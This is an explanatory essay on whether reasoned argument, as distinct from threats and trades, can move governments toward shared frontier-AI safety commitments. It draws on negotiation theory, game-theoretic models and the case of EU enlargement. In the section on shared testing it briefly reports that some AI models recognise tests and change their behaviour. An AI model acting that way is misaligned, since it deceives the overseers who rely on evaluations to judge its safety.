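# Can argument rather than bargaining move states toward shared AI safety commitments?

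## What is the difference between arguing and bargaining?

In a negotiation, governments bargain when they use demands, threats, promises and trades to try to change what the other side does. They argue when they try to change what the other side thinks by giving reasons that both can check. Political scientists have studied the difference since the 1990s in talks on subjects such as climate, child labour, landmines and nuclear weapons. The difference now matters in talks about the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where governments disagree about the facts as well as about who should bear the burdens.

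In an invented case, two states, Arden and Belmar, are discussing whether to tell each other about serious AI accidents. Arden wants a report within three days of any accident, and Belmar wants no such duty.

Suppose first that they bargain. Arden's delegate says that Arden will stop selling Belmar advanced computer chips unless Belmar signs. Belmar's delegate doubts that Arden's chip makers would accept the loss, and says so. Arden then extends the deadline to thirty days and offers to drop a tariff on Belmar's software. Belmar accepts, although nobody in its government thinks any better of accident reports than before.

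Now suppose that they argue. Arden's delegate describes an accident in Arden, where an AI system managing a hospital's power supply misread a sensor and cut the current to two wards. Hospitals in Belmar run the same software. She adds that the two countries already report aircraft accidents to each other under a treaty, for the same reason. Belmar's delegate objects that a detailed report would teach attackers how to break the system. Arden's delegate accepts this, and engineers from both sides find that they can remove the dangerous details from the hospital report without losing the lesson. Belmar agrees to report within thirty days because its officials now believe that the reports will prevent accidents in their own hospitals.

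The two treaties are nearly identical on paper, but they would probably fare differently over time. If Belmar learns to make its own chips and finds other buyers for its software, it will have little reason to keep the treaty it bargained for. The treaty reached through argument has a good chance of lasting until somebody shows that the reports are useless.

### Credibility and validity

*Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller, 2004) describes bargaining as two-sided and arguing as three-sided. When Arden threatens to cut off chips, Belmar only has to judge whether Arden would really do it. That depends on Arden's resources, how much carrying out the threat would hurt Arden, and how easily either side could do without a deal, not on whether Arden is right about hospitals.

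An argument needs something outside the two parties that both can appeal to, which Ulbert and colleagues call an external authority. It may be an earlier treaty, a norm that both accept, or a body of scientific evidence. An audience can also serve this purpose if it decides whose reasons are better. That audience may be other states at the table or the public at home. In the invented case, the external authorities were the accident record and the aviation treaty. Claims about what is right are then judged by consistency and impartiality. Factual claims are judged by proof and consistency, so Arden's wealth does not count as support for its account of the faulty sensor.

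The line between arguing and bargaining can be thin, as the difference between a threat and a warning shows. The political theorist Jon Elster, quoted in Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, defines a threat as a statement about what the speaker will do, and a warning as a statement about what will or may happen whatever the speaker does. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) gives an example from the convention that wrote the United States constitution in 1787. Gunning Bedford, speaking for the small states, said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris answered five days later, "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." Both sides afterwards rephrased their threats as warnings. Similarly, in 1989 Polish government negotiators were careful not to threaten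 the opposition movement Solidarity with Soviet troops. Instead, they warned that Moscow would probably intervene, which neither side wanted, if reform went too far.

Such a warning is often a disguised threat, but whoever issues it is also making a claim that can turn out false, and has to defend it as true. Solidarity could ask whether Moscow was likely to intervene, and could look for evidence.

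### Positions and preferences

Belmar ended with the same position in both versions of the story. A position is what a state says it will accept at a given moment in a negotiation. A preference is how the state ranks the possible outcomes, whatever it says in public. Moravcsik insists on this distinction in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, because positions are transient and tactical while preferences reflect what a government fundamentally wants. Persuasion here means a change in beliefs or preferences caused by reasons. A change of position under pressure or for payment does not count.

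Negotiators often change their positions without being persuaded. Elster gives the example of vote-trading, in which a delegate votes against his own view on a matter he cares little about in exchange for another delegate's vote on one he cares about a great deal. An observer who saw only the votes might think the delegate had changed his mind.

Persuasion can also be modest or ambitious. In the modest form, people learn something new about how to reach a goal they already have, and so come to want different means. In the ambitious form, which Elster thinks is less common, a moral argument changes the goal itself. Belmar's officials were persuaded in the modest way, because they had always wanted safe hospitals and learned that reports would help. Convincing them that they should pay to prevent accidents in other people's hospitals would have been much harder.

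Scholars disagree about how much diplomats can do. Moravcsik holds that a state's preferences come from the groups in its society that the government represents. These preferences exist before the talks begin and, by definition, do not depend on other states' strategies. Those who study arguing hold that preferences can shift during the talks. The two views are closer than they look, because if Belmar's hospitals hear Arden's argument and then press their own government to sign, Moravcsik can count the change as domestic even though a foreign delegate set it off.

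### Where the distinction comes from

Half of the distinction goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Elster (1986) summarises his view as holding that politics should aim at rational agreement rather than compromise. Habermas starts from ordinary speech, where anyone who makes an assertion implies that it is true, that the norms behind it are right, and that he means what he says. A listener can challenge him on each count. Belmar could ask whether the sensor failed, whether a country owes its neighbours this sort of information, and whether Arden wants safety or Belmar's industrial secrets. The last question is the hardest to settle by talking, because Belmar can compare Arden's words with its deeds but in the end has to decide whether to trust it.

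Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, traces Elster's idea of arguing to Habermas and his idea of bargaining to Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analysed threats and promises. Elster brought the two ideas together and applied them to real debates, notably in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), which compares the American convention of 1787 with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791.

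International relations scholars began debating the difference between arguing and bargaining in a German journal in 1994. Thomas Risse, a political scientist in Berlin, brought the debate to English readers in his article "Let's Argue!" (2000). In his collected essays, *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, which reprint the article, he answers two objections that newcomers to the subject are likely to raise.

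One objection is that diplomats from different countries lack the common language, history and assumptions that argument requires. Risse replies that states have more common ground where they have worked for years within the same institutions, as in trade or human rights, and less elsewhere. Where they have little, negotiators can build some. In the Cold War, Soviet and Western delegates regularly exchanged memories of the Second World War before they turned to business, and Risse thinks this helped them trust one another's word.

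The other objection is that power is present even when states argue. Risse concedes much of this. He writes that in the United Nations Security Council, Cameroon probably has to argue much harder than the United States to win support for the same view. For him, the important question is how far power explains the result. If a weak state prevails, or a strong one changes its mind against its apparent interest, argument has probably contributed. This reply is sensible, but in many cases the strong state wins and also has decent reasons, so the outcome alone is very little evidence of whether argument mattered.

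Most real negotiations mix arguing and bargaining. Ulbert and colleagues studied a series of multilateral negotiations and found that pure arguing was as rare as pure bargaining. Governments constantly justify their demands with norms and evidence, and they still have interests at stake when they give reasons. Risse's example is a wage dispute. Employers and unions may fight over the figure with strikes and lockouts, but before they can bargain over it, they need some common understanding of whether pay should follow inflation, profits or productivity.

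Arguing also does not require pure motives. Ulbert and colleagues first assumed that people who argue must be seeking the truth, but dropped this assumption, partly because nobody can observe a diplomat's motives with any certainty. A delegate who gives checkable reasons is arguing, even if her only aim is to win. This definition makes arguing easier to identify, but also makes its presence less significant. Eriksen adds that self-interest is just as hard to observe as sincerity, and he criticises Elster for assuming without proof that bargaining is more basic than arguing. By 2010 the debate had moved on from whether negotiators argue at all. In *Deliberation in negotiations*, Risse and Kleine (2010) say the new frontier is understanding when arguments change what negotiators want, and so lead to results that bargaining alone would not easily explain.

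### What governments fear from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising medical research or planning a delivery route. Developers train these systems on enormous amounts of data, using very large numbers of specialised chips. They do not program the abilities line by line, so they often have to test a system to find out what it can do. Some systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction.

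*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and over a hundred other experts, is the nearest thing to a common scientific account of the dangers of AI. Governments at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, asked for the series. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each named a representative to the report's advisory panel. The experts sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Talks on safety commitments mostly concern malicious use and malfunctions.

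Misuse is the best-documented danger. According to the Australian news agency AAP, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. In 2025, an AI agent placed among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. The danger from biological and chemical weapons is more contested. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that experts are substantially uncertain how much AI raises the real risk, since making such weapons still involves practical obstacles.

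Accidents happen when a system fails to do what its users intended, for example by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving bad medical advice. No combination of current methods prevents all such failures, and agents add to the problem because they leave people less time to step in. Loss of control is more extreme. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. In February 2026 the experts still treated this as a hypothesis. They also called the general course of the technology "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

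Hardly any government wants these things to happen, but governments still need persuading because the burden of prevention falls unevenly. A state whose companies lead the market would lose sales under a strict rule, while a state with no such companies would lose little and might gain time to catch up. States also have military reasons to resist commitments. A system that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks can find them in an enemy's, and a general staff that has such a tool will not readily describe it to a rival. Many other countries can neither build frontier systems nor count on buying access to them. Their governments may well suspect that safety rules will preserve other countries' lead, and they may care more about getting the technology for their clinics and schools than about slowing it down.

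Two governments could accept every finding in an expert report on the dangers of AI and still rank the possible treaties differently. The evidence can correct mistaken beliefs about the danger, but it does not by itself show what each government should give up.

### Four kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a state's promise to report, test or limit the development or use of frontier AI, or to open it to inspection. These four kinds of commitment require states to make very different sacrifices.

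A state usually gives up the least by agreeing to report incidents. After an incident, it tells others what went wrong, as Arden and Belmar agreed to do. It risks some embarrassment and may reveal a weakness, but it decides what goes into the report and can still build what it likes.

Shared testing lets other states learn what a system can do before anything has gone wrong. Two governments might agree on a common test of whether a system helps a beginner attack a power grid, run it separately and exchange the results. Or each might let the other's experts take part. A rival could learn from the results how far ahead or behind it is, so even governments that take the danger seriously may be reluctant to take part. AAP's summary of the experts' findings also notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a reassuring score may be weaker evidence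 of safety than both sides hoped.

Limits on developing or using AI require a state to give something up. It might promise not to train systems above a certain size, or not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The nuclear promise requires almost no sacrifice if no general wanted to hand over that decision anyway. A cap on training is a much larger concession because it threatens the commercial and military lead that companies and governments are spending heavily to gain. A state that keeps to a cap also has to worry about a rival that does not.

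Inspection lets outsiders check, perhaps by visiting data centres, counting chips or examining the records of how a company trained a system. It comes last here because it exposes secrets and takes away the option of signing a limit and quietly ignoring it. The order is only rough, since a visit to one building would demand less of a state than a ban on all new training. A state that refuses inspection also weakens its own arguments. If Belmar says that it has stopped training a dangerous system and Arden cannot check, Arden has no external authority to consult and must decide whether to believe Belmar.

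## How can words change what a self-interested government does?

A government that cares only about its own interests can still change course because of what another government tells it. New information may show it that it has misjudged those interests, and a moral argument may change what it wants. Even if it hasn't changed its mind, it may give way to avoid contradicting its earlier statements or to gain other states' respect. Someone may also persuade it to see the issue as a different kind of problem, to which different facts and rules apply. Each of these five routes works under different conditions.

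### New beliefs about the facts

A rationalist theory called functional persuasion holds that whenever arguments move a negotiator, they do so through facts, without changing anyone's goals. On this view, all persuasion is of the modest kind that moved Belmar's officials.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a change of belief can alter what two rival states do. Arden and Belmar are each deciding whether to race to build a more capable AI system or to show restraint. Racing alone is worth 4 to a state, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2, and restraint while the other races 0. Each state then subtracts c, the harm it expects to suffer from accidents if it races, from the value of racing.

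If Arden expects Belmar to restrain itself, racing gives Arden 4 − c and restraint gives it 3, so Arden races when c is below 1. If Arden expects Belmar to race, racing gives Arden 2 − c and restraint gives it 0, so Arden races when c is below 2.

| Believed accident cost, c | Racing pays, if the other restrains (restraint pays 3) | Racing pays, if the other races (restraint pays 0) | Best choice |
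|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 | Do what the other does |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

When c is 0.8, both states race and get 1.2 each, although joint restraint would have given each of them 3. Promises do not help, and only an enforceable bargain will hold the two states back. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a promise. The speaker must want to keep it if the listener believes it, and must want the listener to believe it only if it is true. When c is below 1, Arden's promise to restrain fails both tests, because Arden would do better by breaking it and would like Belmar to believe it whether or not it was true.

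When c is between 1 and 2, each state will restrain itself only if it is sure enough that the other will too. The higher c is, the less sure it needs to be. At 1.7, Arden restrains itself if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that Belmar will too. At 1.1, it needs to be more than 90% sure. Evidence of danger and trust in the rival can therefore partly replace each other.

A promise made in this middle range is one that Arden would want to keep if Belmar believed it. But an Arden that secretly meant to race would also want Belmar to hold back, and would make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that listeners should therefore ignore such promises. Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk still helps a good deal. They point out that antitrust law discourages rival firms from discussing prices, even though a firm that meant to cheat would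 make the same friendly proposal as one that didn't. Experiments, they add, generally support the law's premise that such talk helps firms collude.

Above 2, Arden restrains itself even if it expects Belmar to race. Convincing Arden of the danger is enough, without a promise or a treaty.

### Why a rival's warning may change nothing

Suppose c is four times the probability that a state assigns to a serious hazard. Both states start at 20%, so c is 0.8 and both race. That probability would have to rise above 25% in both states for assurance to work, and above 50% for restraint to become each state's best choice whatever the other does.

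Belmar's delegate now warns Arden that the hazard is real. Arden knows that she would give the same warning even if it weren't, because Belmar gains from Arden's restraint either way. Arden therefore learns nothing from the warning, and its estimate stays at 20%.

Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them requires no sacrifice and binds nobody, but they can still convey information. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows how able she is when the employer does not. If an able Sally would enjoy a demanding job and a less able Sally would hate it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

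Most negotiations fall between these two cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that when a speaker knows more than a listener and their interests only partly overlap, the speaker reports only a range that contains what she has seen. If the two settle on the most informative way of talking open to them, the listener does better the closer their interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof, but the theorem about these ranges was correct.

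An invented example shows why a vague message can be believable when an exact one is not. Belmar knows how dangerous a certain system is on a scale from 0 to 100, while Arden knows only that every level is equally likely. Belmar wants Arden to believe the level is 10 points higher than it is. If Belmar gave exact figures, it would add 10, Arden would learn to subtract 10, and Belmar would then add 20. If Belmar can instead say only "low", meaning 0 to 30, or "high", meaning 30 to 100, Arden takes "low" to mean about 15 and "high" to mean about 65. When the true level is 20, Belmar wants Arden to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65. Belmar therefore truthfully says "low", because "high" would exaggerate the danger by much more than it wants.

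No finer scale would work with a bias of 10 points. If Belmar wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, Arden could trust it to choose honestly among up to five levels. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its statements would carry no information.

Real people seem somewhat more honest than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk to each other did better than should have been possible in theory, apparently because some of them told the truth when lying would have benefited them. A finance ministry with a team of lawyers may be less honest.

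### What a trusted test can do

A test can succeed where the warning failed if neither state controls the result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under verifiable disclosure, a state with a good result has strong reason to show it, so a rival can take a refusal as a sign of a bad one.

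Suppose Arden and Belmar agree on a test that detects 90% of real hazards and gives a false alarm for 30% of harmless systems. Of 100 systems like the one they are worried about, they expect 20 to be hazardous. The test would flag 18 of those and 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Since 18 of the 42 alarms would be genuine, an alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 20% to 43%. The believed cost c rises from 0.8 to 1.7, and each state is now willing to restrain if it thinks the other probably will.

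More than half of the test's alarms are false, but an alarm still turns a situation in which promises are useless into one in which they might work. A second alarm, from a test with errors independent of the first test's, would raise the probability to 69% and c to 2.8. Both states would then show restraint without any assurance.

A state's initial estimate matters as much as the quality of the test. If Arden had begun at 5%, the first alarm would have raised its estimate only to 14%, and with c still near 0.5, it would have kept racing. Sceptics who ignore a worrying result may therefore be reasoning well from a lower initial estimate.

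A fair test can also find no sign of a hazard. That result would lower the probability of a hazard from 20% to about 3%, and both states would race with more confidence. Anyone who proposes shared testing in the hope of slowing a race has to accept this possibility, because a test that could only indicate danger would be as uninformative as Belmar's delegate.

The model treats each government as a single decision-maker, though a defence ministry and a health ministry may read the same result differently. It also assumes that both states start from the same estimate and trust the same test. They choose only once, so neither can punish the other later or catch up after falling behind. Moral considerations are left out entirely.

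The model's most serious fault, for frontier AI, is that it assumes each state is harmed only by its own accidents. A system that escaped control in Belmar could do just as much harm in Arden. Suppose the harm would be equal, and that a second racer would add nothing to the danger. If Belmar races, Arden gets 2 − c from racing and 0 − c from holding back, so racing is better however large c is. Convincing both governments of the danger would then never be enough by itself, because each would also need assurance that the other would hold back.

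### New views of what is right

Moral arguments can change what a government wants. Suppose Arden comes to think it wrong to use a lead in AI to dominate its neighbour, so racing alone is worth 2.5 to it instead of 4. It still puts the danger at 20%, which reduces the value of racing alone to 1.7. That is less than the 3 it gets from joint restraint, so Arden will restrain if Belmar does. If Belmar races, Arden will race too, because racing yields 1.2 and restraining alone yields 0. The moral argument has made Arden willing to keep an agreement, but not to stop alone.

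According to Risse's "Let's Argue!", argument can change a government's position only if the people in the room are open to challenge, stop treating their interests as fixed, and treat one another as equals while they talk. He expects this to happen more often when governments are unsure what they want or do not understand the situation they are in. Other research on persuasion inside international institutions suggests that it works better in small groups whose work is removed from politics. A dozen officials who meet every month are better placed to change one another's minds than two hundred delegates giving speeches.

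Governments can also do the right thing without anyone having convinced them. *Arguing, Bargaining and All That* (Müller, 2004) discusses communicative action, Habermas's term for talk that aims at agreement, alongside rationalist theory and the "logic of appropriateness". Under that logic, officials follow whatever rule fits their role, often out of habit. For example, a diplomat who would never open another embassy's mail has probably not weighed any arguments about it.

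The theory's weak spot is the "better argument", which is supposed to be both the argument that deserves to win and the one that does win. Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, calls this combination self-defeating. Bad arguments often win, so a scholar who explains a treaty by the quality of the arguments for it needs some way of judging them other than their success.

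Functional persuasion is also an alternative explanation for many apparent conversions. A government that drops its opposition to a treaty after hearing a moral appeal may have kept the same goals but learned from the appeal that its voters or allies care more about the issue than it had thought.

### Rhetorical entrapment

A government may also have to act on a principle because it has endorsed that principle in public, even if it did so insincerely. This is called rhetorical entrapment. The political scientist Schimmelfennig developed the idea in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union (EU) offered membership to ten formerly communist countries when most of its members did not want to.

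In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, were pressing for an early commitment. The others had reasons to delay. The candidates' economies together were 3% the size of the Union's, but they had 44% as much productive land, and about 80% of the Union's budget went to farm subsidies and help for poorer regions. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland received much of this money and stood to lose some of it. France feared that the new members would side with Germany.

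The candidates had very little to bargain with. Most of them did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the Union, while they accounted on average for no more than 5% of its members' external trade. They could not credibly threaten to close their markets, nor could Germany and Britain credibly threaten to leave and form their own club. As one would expect, the agreements that the first candidates signed in December 1991 gave them closer trade ties but made exceptions for goods in which they were competitive, such as farm produce, textiles and steel. The agreements mentioned membership only as the candidates' own goal.

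Yet in June 1993, at a summit in Copenhagen, the member governments agreed that these countries "shall become members". They opened detailed talks with five of the countries in March 1998, before anyone could calculate what the necessary reforms would cost, and all ten had joined by 2007. In the meantime, nobody had gained new threats to use in bargaining or compensated the reluctant members.

Schimmelfennig's explanation begins decades earlier. The Community's founding treaty allowed any European state to apply, and during the Cold War western leaders regularly declared that Europe did not end at the Iron Curtain. These declarations had no practical consequences as long as the eastern countries could not apply. In 1989, as communist rule collapsed, the leaders declared again that they wanted to overcome Europe's divisions. The new governments in the east took this as a promise of membership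 and began to quote it.

Supporters inside the Community quoted it too. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained in 1991 about leaders who made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, argued that the Community could not call these countries part of Europe and then refuse to admit them. Her motives were mixed, since her government apparently hoped that enlargement would make the Community less tightly integrated.

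The reluctant governments could have attacked the principle, the people who invoked it, or its application to this case. To attack the principle of a free and united Europe, they would have had to disown the reason they gave for their own membership. They might have questioned Britain's sincerity, but not easily that of Germany, which wanted closer integration as well as enlargement, or that of Václav Havel, the former dissident who had become the Czech president. They could rightly say that the candidates were not ready to join, but nobody was proposing to admit them at once. The supporters asked only for a commitment in principle, followed by a series of steps that each required little and made the next one harder to refuse.

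France is one example of how this worked. President François Mitterrand felt that resisting enlargement put him in a morally awkward position, according to the memoirs of his adviser Hubert Védrine. In 1991, France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that supported their hopes of joining the European Community, but it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. The Hungarian prime minister, József Antall, promptly announced that he had "confidence in the French President's word."

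None of this persuaded the opponents. They stopped objecting in public but defended their interests wherever they could still do so respectably. At several summits, leaders hardly discussed the goal of enlargement and then fought over minor trade concessions. Entrapment did not change the opponents' minds, which is a limit but also a strength, since it can work on governments that no argument would convince.

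Schimmelfennig admits a weakness in the evidence. If entrapment silences governments, the main sign of it is that they did not object, but a government may keep quiet for other reasons. In 1993, for instance, it could expect not to have to honour the promise for many years. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* that other scholars dispute his claim that self-interest would have led only to association. The case is fairly strong evidence that past words limited what governments could say, and somewhat weaker evidence that those words decided the result.

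Entrapment works only if a government has publicly endorsed a principle that is too clear for the government to explain its way out of easily. The government must also belong to a community whose opinion of its honesty it cares about. If Belmar has declared that every state should report serious AI accidents within a month, Arden can ask for an overdue report, whereas a declaration that AI should be safe would give Arden almost nothing to hold Belmar to.

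The trap fails on governments that do not feel bound by the group's norms. In the collection by Leuffen and colleagues, Ulrich Sedelmeier examined vetoes against countries seeking to join the EU or NATO, the western military alliance. He found that the theory performed well overall, but that its success depended on how far members felt bound by those norms. Hungary and Türkiye, for example, held up Sweden's entry into NATO. Sandra Lavenex describes a failure within the EU. Human rights are as central to the EU's identity as the unity of Europe, yet its members have kept up the language of rights while treating refugees from outside Europe in ways that contradict it, which she calls organised hypocrisy. This suggests that a principle needs powerful supporters as well as clear wording.

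### Social influence

Praise and disapproval can move a government even when it has made no promise it could break. Johnston's *Social States*, a study that covers China's part in international security institutions, describes three ways such institutions change their members: mimicking (copying what other members do), persuasion and social influence. Under social influence, a state changes its position to gain status or avoid isolation, without changing its mind. The state values the praise itself, apart from any money or trade that may follow.

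In the EU case, for example, Belgium, France and Italy declared in 1997 that the Union had to reform its institutions before it could enlarge, and added that they were not trying to block anyone. Other governments hesitated to sign, even though the argument was respectable, because they might then look opposed to the candidate countries.

In the model, a loss of standing lowers the value of racing. If the chance of a hazard is 20%, Arden gets 3.2 by racing against a restrained Belmar and 3 by showing restraint too, so disapproval that lowers its payoff from racing by more than 0.2 makes restraint the better choice. If the chance is 5%, disapproval would have to lower that payoff by more than 0.8. Social influence is therefore most useful when a government is nearly indifferent between racing and restraint, and it may do very little against a strong commercial or military interest.

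Whether praise and blame work depends on whose opinion a government values. Foreign disapproval may even help a leader whose supporters admire defiance. Some psychological theories of group identity predict that shaming will lead people to rally around their own side, including the practice that outsiders condemn. Other states must also be able to see what the government is doing. Otherwise it can accept praise for its restraint while continuing the work in secret, and a government that doesn't believe the work is dangerous may do this more readily than one that does.

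### Reframing, at the table and at home

A delegate who is losing an argument may do better to reframe the issue, which means presenting it as a different kind of problem so that different norms and evidence apply. The campaign against landmines, for example, presented a military question as a humanitarian one.

Denmark, Italy and Sweden argued for a wider EU enlargement in 1997, when the Commission proposed opening membership talks with only five of the ten candidates. Each had favourites among the other five. Sweden and Denmark wanted the Baltic states in, and Italy supported Bulgaria and Romania. A debate about which candidates were readiest would have gone against them, so they argued that choosing five would draw a new dividing line across Europe and discourage reformers in the countries left outside. The Union formally opened the process to all ten. The political scientist Lykke Friis,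 whom Schimmelfennig cites, attributes this to how the three linked their case to the Union's picture of itself as a club for all Europeans.

Ukraine's supporters did something similar in 2022. The EU had previously dealt with Ukraine under policies designed for neighbours that would not become candidates. Ukraine applied five days after the Russian invasion began and became a candidate within four months. In the collection by Leuffen and colleagues, Antoaneta Dimitrova shows how Ukraine's supporters presented membership as something the EU owed a country fighting for European values. But the invasion had also changed every member's security interests, so the new framing was not the only reason for the decision.

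A new frame needs some basis in fact, or the other side will point out that it does not fit. The delegate also has to defend it when challenged. Ulbert and colleagues observe that negotiators who keep repeating the same lines tend to defeat themselves, because their counterparts usually have some power to block the result.

In two-level arguing, negotiators have to justify a position both to the other delegations and to their own government and public, so a frame that persuades the other delegations can still fail at home. For example, after the EU signed an association agreement with Ukraine in 2014, Dutch voters rejected it in a referendum, with turnout just above the 30% needed for a valid result. The Dutch government could not ratify until it had negotiated an addendum with all the other EU members stating that the agreement gave Ukraine no prospect of joining the Union.

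A good frame can help by giving a minister reasons that work both in negotiations and at home. If Arden and Belmar treat accident reports as a matter of hospital safety, Belmar's health minister can defend them in parliament more easily than if they were a concession to a rival. This becomes harder when the two audiences want to hear different things. Arden's delegate may tell Belmar that the reports will protect patients in both countries, while her minister tells voters that they will reveal the weaknesses of Belmar's software, and Belmar's officials will read both statements.

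Schimmelfennig has argued that a community's norms influence a decision more when it is more public, since everyone can see who is breaking them. But Leuffen and colleagues ask whether this still holds now that European integration is openly contested and greater visibility can bring out nationalist opposition. A delegate may want a small, private meeting when she is trying to change her counterparts' minds, but she needs public attention to hold them to their promises.

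## How can researchers tell persuasion from pressure?

When Belmar drops its objection to accident reports, an observer can see the new position, but not whether the hospital record or the threat to its chip supply caused the change. The minutes could be the same in either case, because negotiators under pressure also give reasons. Researchers have tried to distinguish persuasion from pressure by counting arguments in transcripts, following positions through a whole negotiation, and asking the negotiators.

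### Counting arguments

Counting types of utterance looks like the most objective method, but the totals are hard to interpret. A researcher sorts each utterance by what the speaker is doing with it, such as asserting, justifying, demanding or threatening, and compares the totals. Katharina Holzinger, a German political scientist, published such an analysis in 2001, based on speech-act theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing things. Its title translates as "Bargaining instead of arguing or bargaining through arguing?" The second possibility makes the totals hard to interpret, because a delegate who wants a later deadline can press for it by giving only reasons.

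In the commentary *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig* ("talk is (still) not cheap", 2017), Risse objects that justifications nearly always outnumber threats and promises, so a count will make almost any negotiation look like a reasoned discussion. Yet one well-placed threat often has more effect than a hundred clever arguments. Ulbert and colleagues agree, and think a researcher can tell the two kinds of utterance apart but can conclude nothing from the number of each.

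Some invented percentages show why. Suppose an observer thinks persuasion and pressure are equally likely explanations for Belmar's change of position. If 95% of persuaded governments give reasons for their new position, and so do 90% of pressured ones, then hearing Belmar give reasons raises the probability of persuasion only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that 30% of persuaded governments openly concede a point against their own instructions, but only 5% of pressured ones do. If Belmar's delegate does this, the probability rises from 50% to 86%. The useful evidence is behavior that would be rare if pressure had caused the change, and it may be a single sentence in a 500-page transcript.

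### Following a negotiation from start to finish

Ulbert, Risse and Müller looked for evidence of persuasion in a series of case studies. They chose multilateral negotiations as a hard test, because diplomats arrive with instructions to advance their country's interests. If arguments make a difference there, they probably matter in easier settings too.

The researchers picked seven negotiations based on how many agreed rules and procedures already surrounded the talks, and whether the parties mainly had to write common rules or divide up costs and benefits. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the talks on the International Labour Organization's child labour convention were mainly about writing common rules, and many rules and procedures were already in place. The talks on the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court were also about writing common rules,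 but began with few agreed ones. Among the talks about dividing costs and benefits, the European Union's negotiations on greenhouse gas limits had many agreed rules and procedures, while the United Nations trade and development conference had few. The global climate talks appear twice because they started with few agreed rules and later acquired many.

The team mainly used process tracing, reconstructing step by step how one event in a negotiation led to the next. Where they could, they compared each government's statements before the talks, at the opening, at later stages and when it explained the result. They looked for new objectives and new reasoning, such as an appeal to a norm that the government had previously rejected or never mentioned. They also asked how the talks would have gone if nobody had argued. They did not count an agreement as a sign of persuasion, since bargaining also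 produces agreements.

Ulbert and colleagues used five signs that arguing had affected a negotiation:

1. The balance of power cannot explain the result, because it goes against the will of the more powerful parties.
2. The result goes beyond what the parties wanted at the outset, and their original preferences cannot explain it.
3. A government's preferences shift markedly, especially a powerful government's, and the reasons it gives shift with them.
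4. A negotiator explicitly concedes an argument and changes position, and events outside the talks cannot explain the change.
5. The parties come to explain and justify their positions or the result in similar terms, which differ markedly from the terms they started with.

These signs are much better than a count, but each can mislead. A powerful state may lose because many weaker states have isolated it, which is social influence and not persuasion. Researchers have to infer a shift in preferences from statements, so the inference is only as reliable as the statements.

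The last sign matters because parties to a compromise don't need to agree on why they signed. Arden's minister could tell voters that accident reports protect patients, while Belmar's minister tells hers that signing preserved the supply of chips. If both ministers talk about patients, persuasion is more likely, though two delegations can also agree on what to tell the press. An explicit concession is harder to fake and puts the speaker at some disadvantage, but a researcher can find it only if someone wrote down what was said.

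The research team had written records of the talks for only four of its eight cases (with the climate talks counted twice), and could observe only the nuclear and climate negotiations. Elsewhere, they reconstructed events from official documents, reports by campaign groups, and interviews with people who struggled to remember who had argued what. They dropped the EU emissions case for lack of data. Their funding ended after the first period, and the researchers, several of whom were finishing doctorates on other money, could not develop the remaining cases as far as planned.

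### Eight hypotheses and their verdicts

The project looked for the conditions under which arguing works. The team drew eight hypotheses from earlier research and checked them against the cases.

| Arguing should have more effect when ... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Many agreed norms, rules and procedures surround the talks | Holds in general, though active individuals and organisations can make up for missing norms |
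| Democracies are the main opponents | Open, with doubts that democracies' negotiators argue better |
| The talks are private, and the parties' preferences are few and fixed | Open; depends on further conditions |
| More liberal democracies take part, as speakers and as audiences | Open; depends on further conditions |
| The problem is regulatory, not one of dividing costs and benefits | Fails |
| The parties are unsure about the problem and their own interests | Uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient |
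| The speaker is neutral, or has recognised knowledge or moral authority | Holds strongly |
| The argument fits what listeners already believe or accept | Holds strongly |

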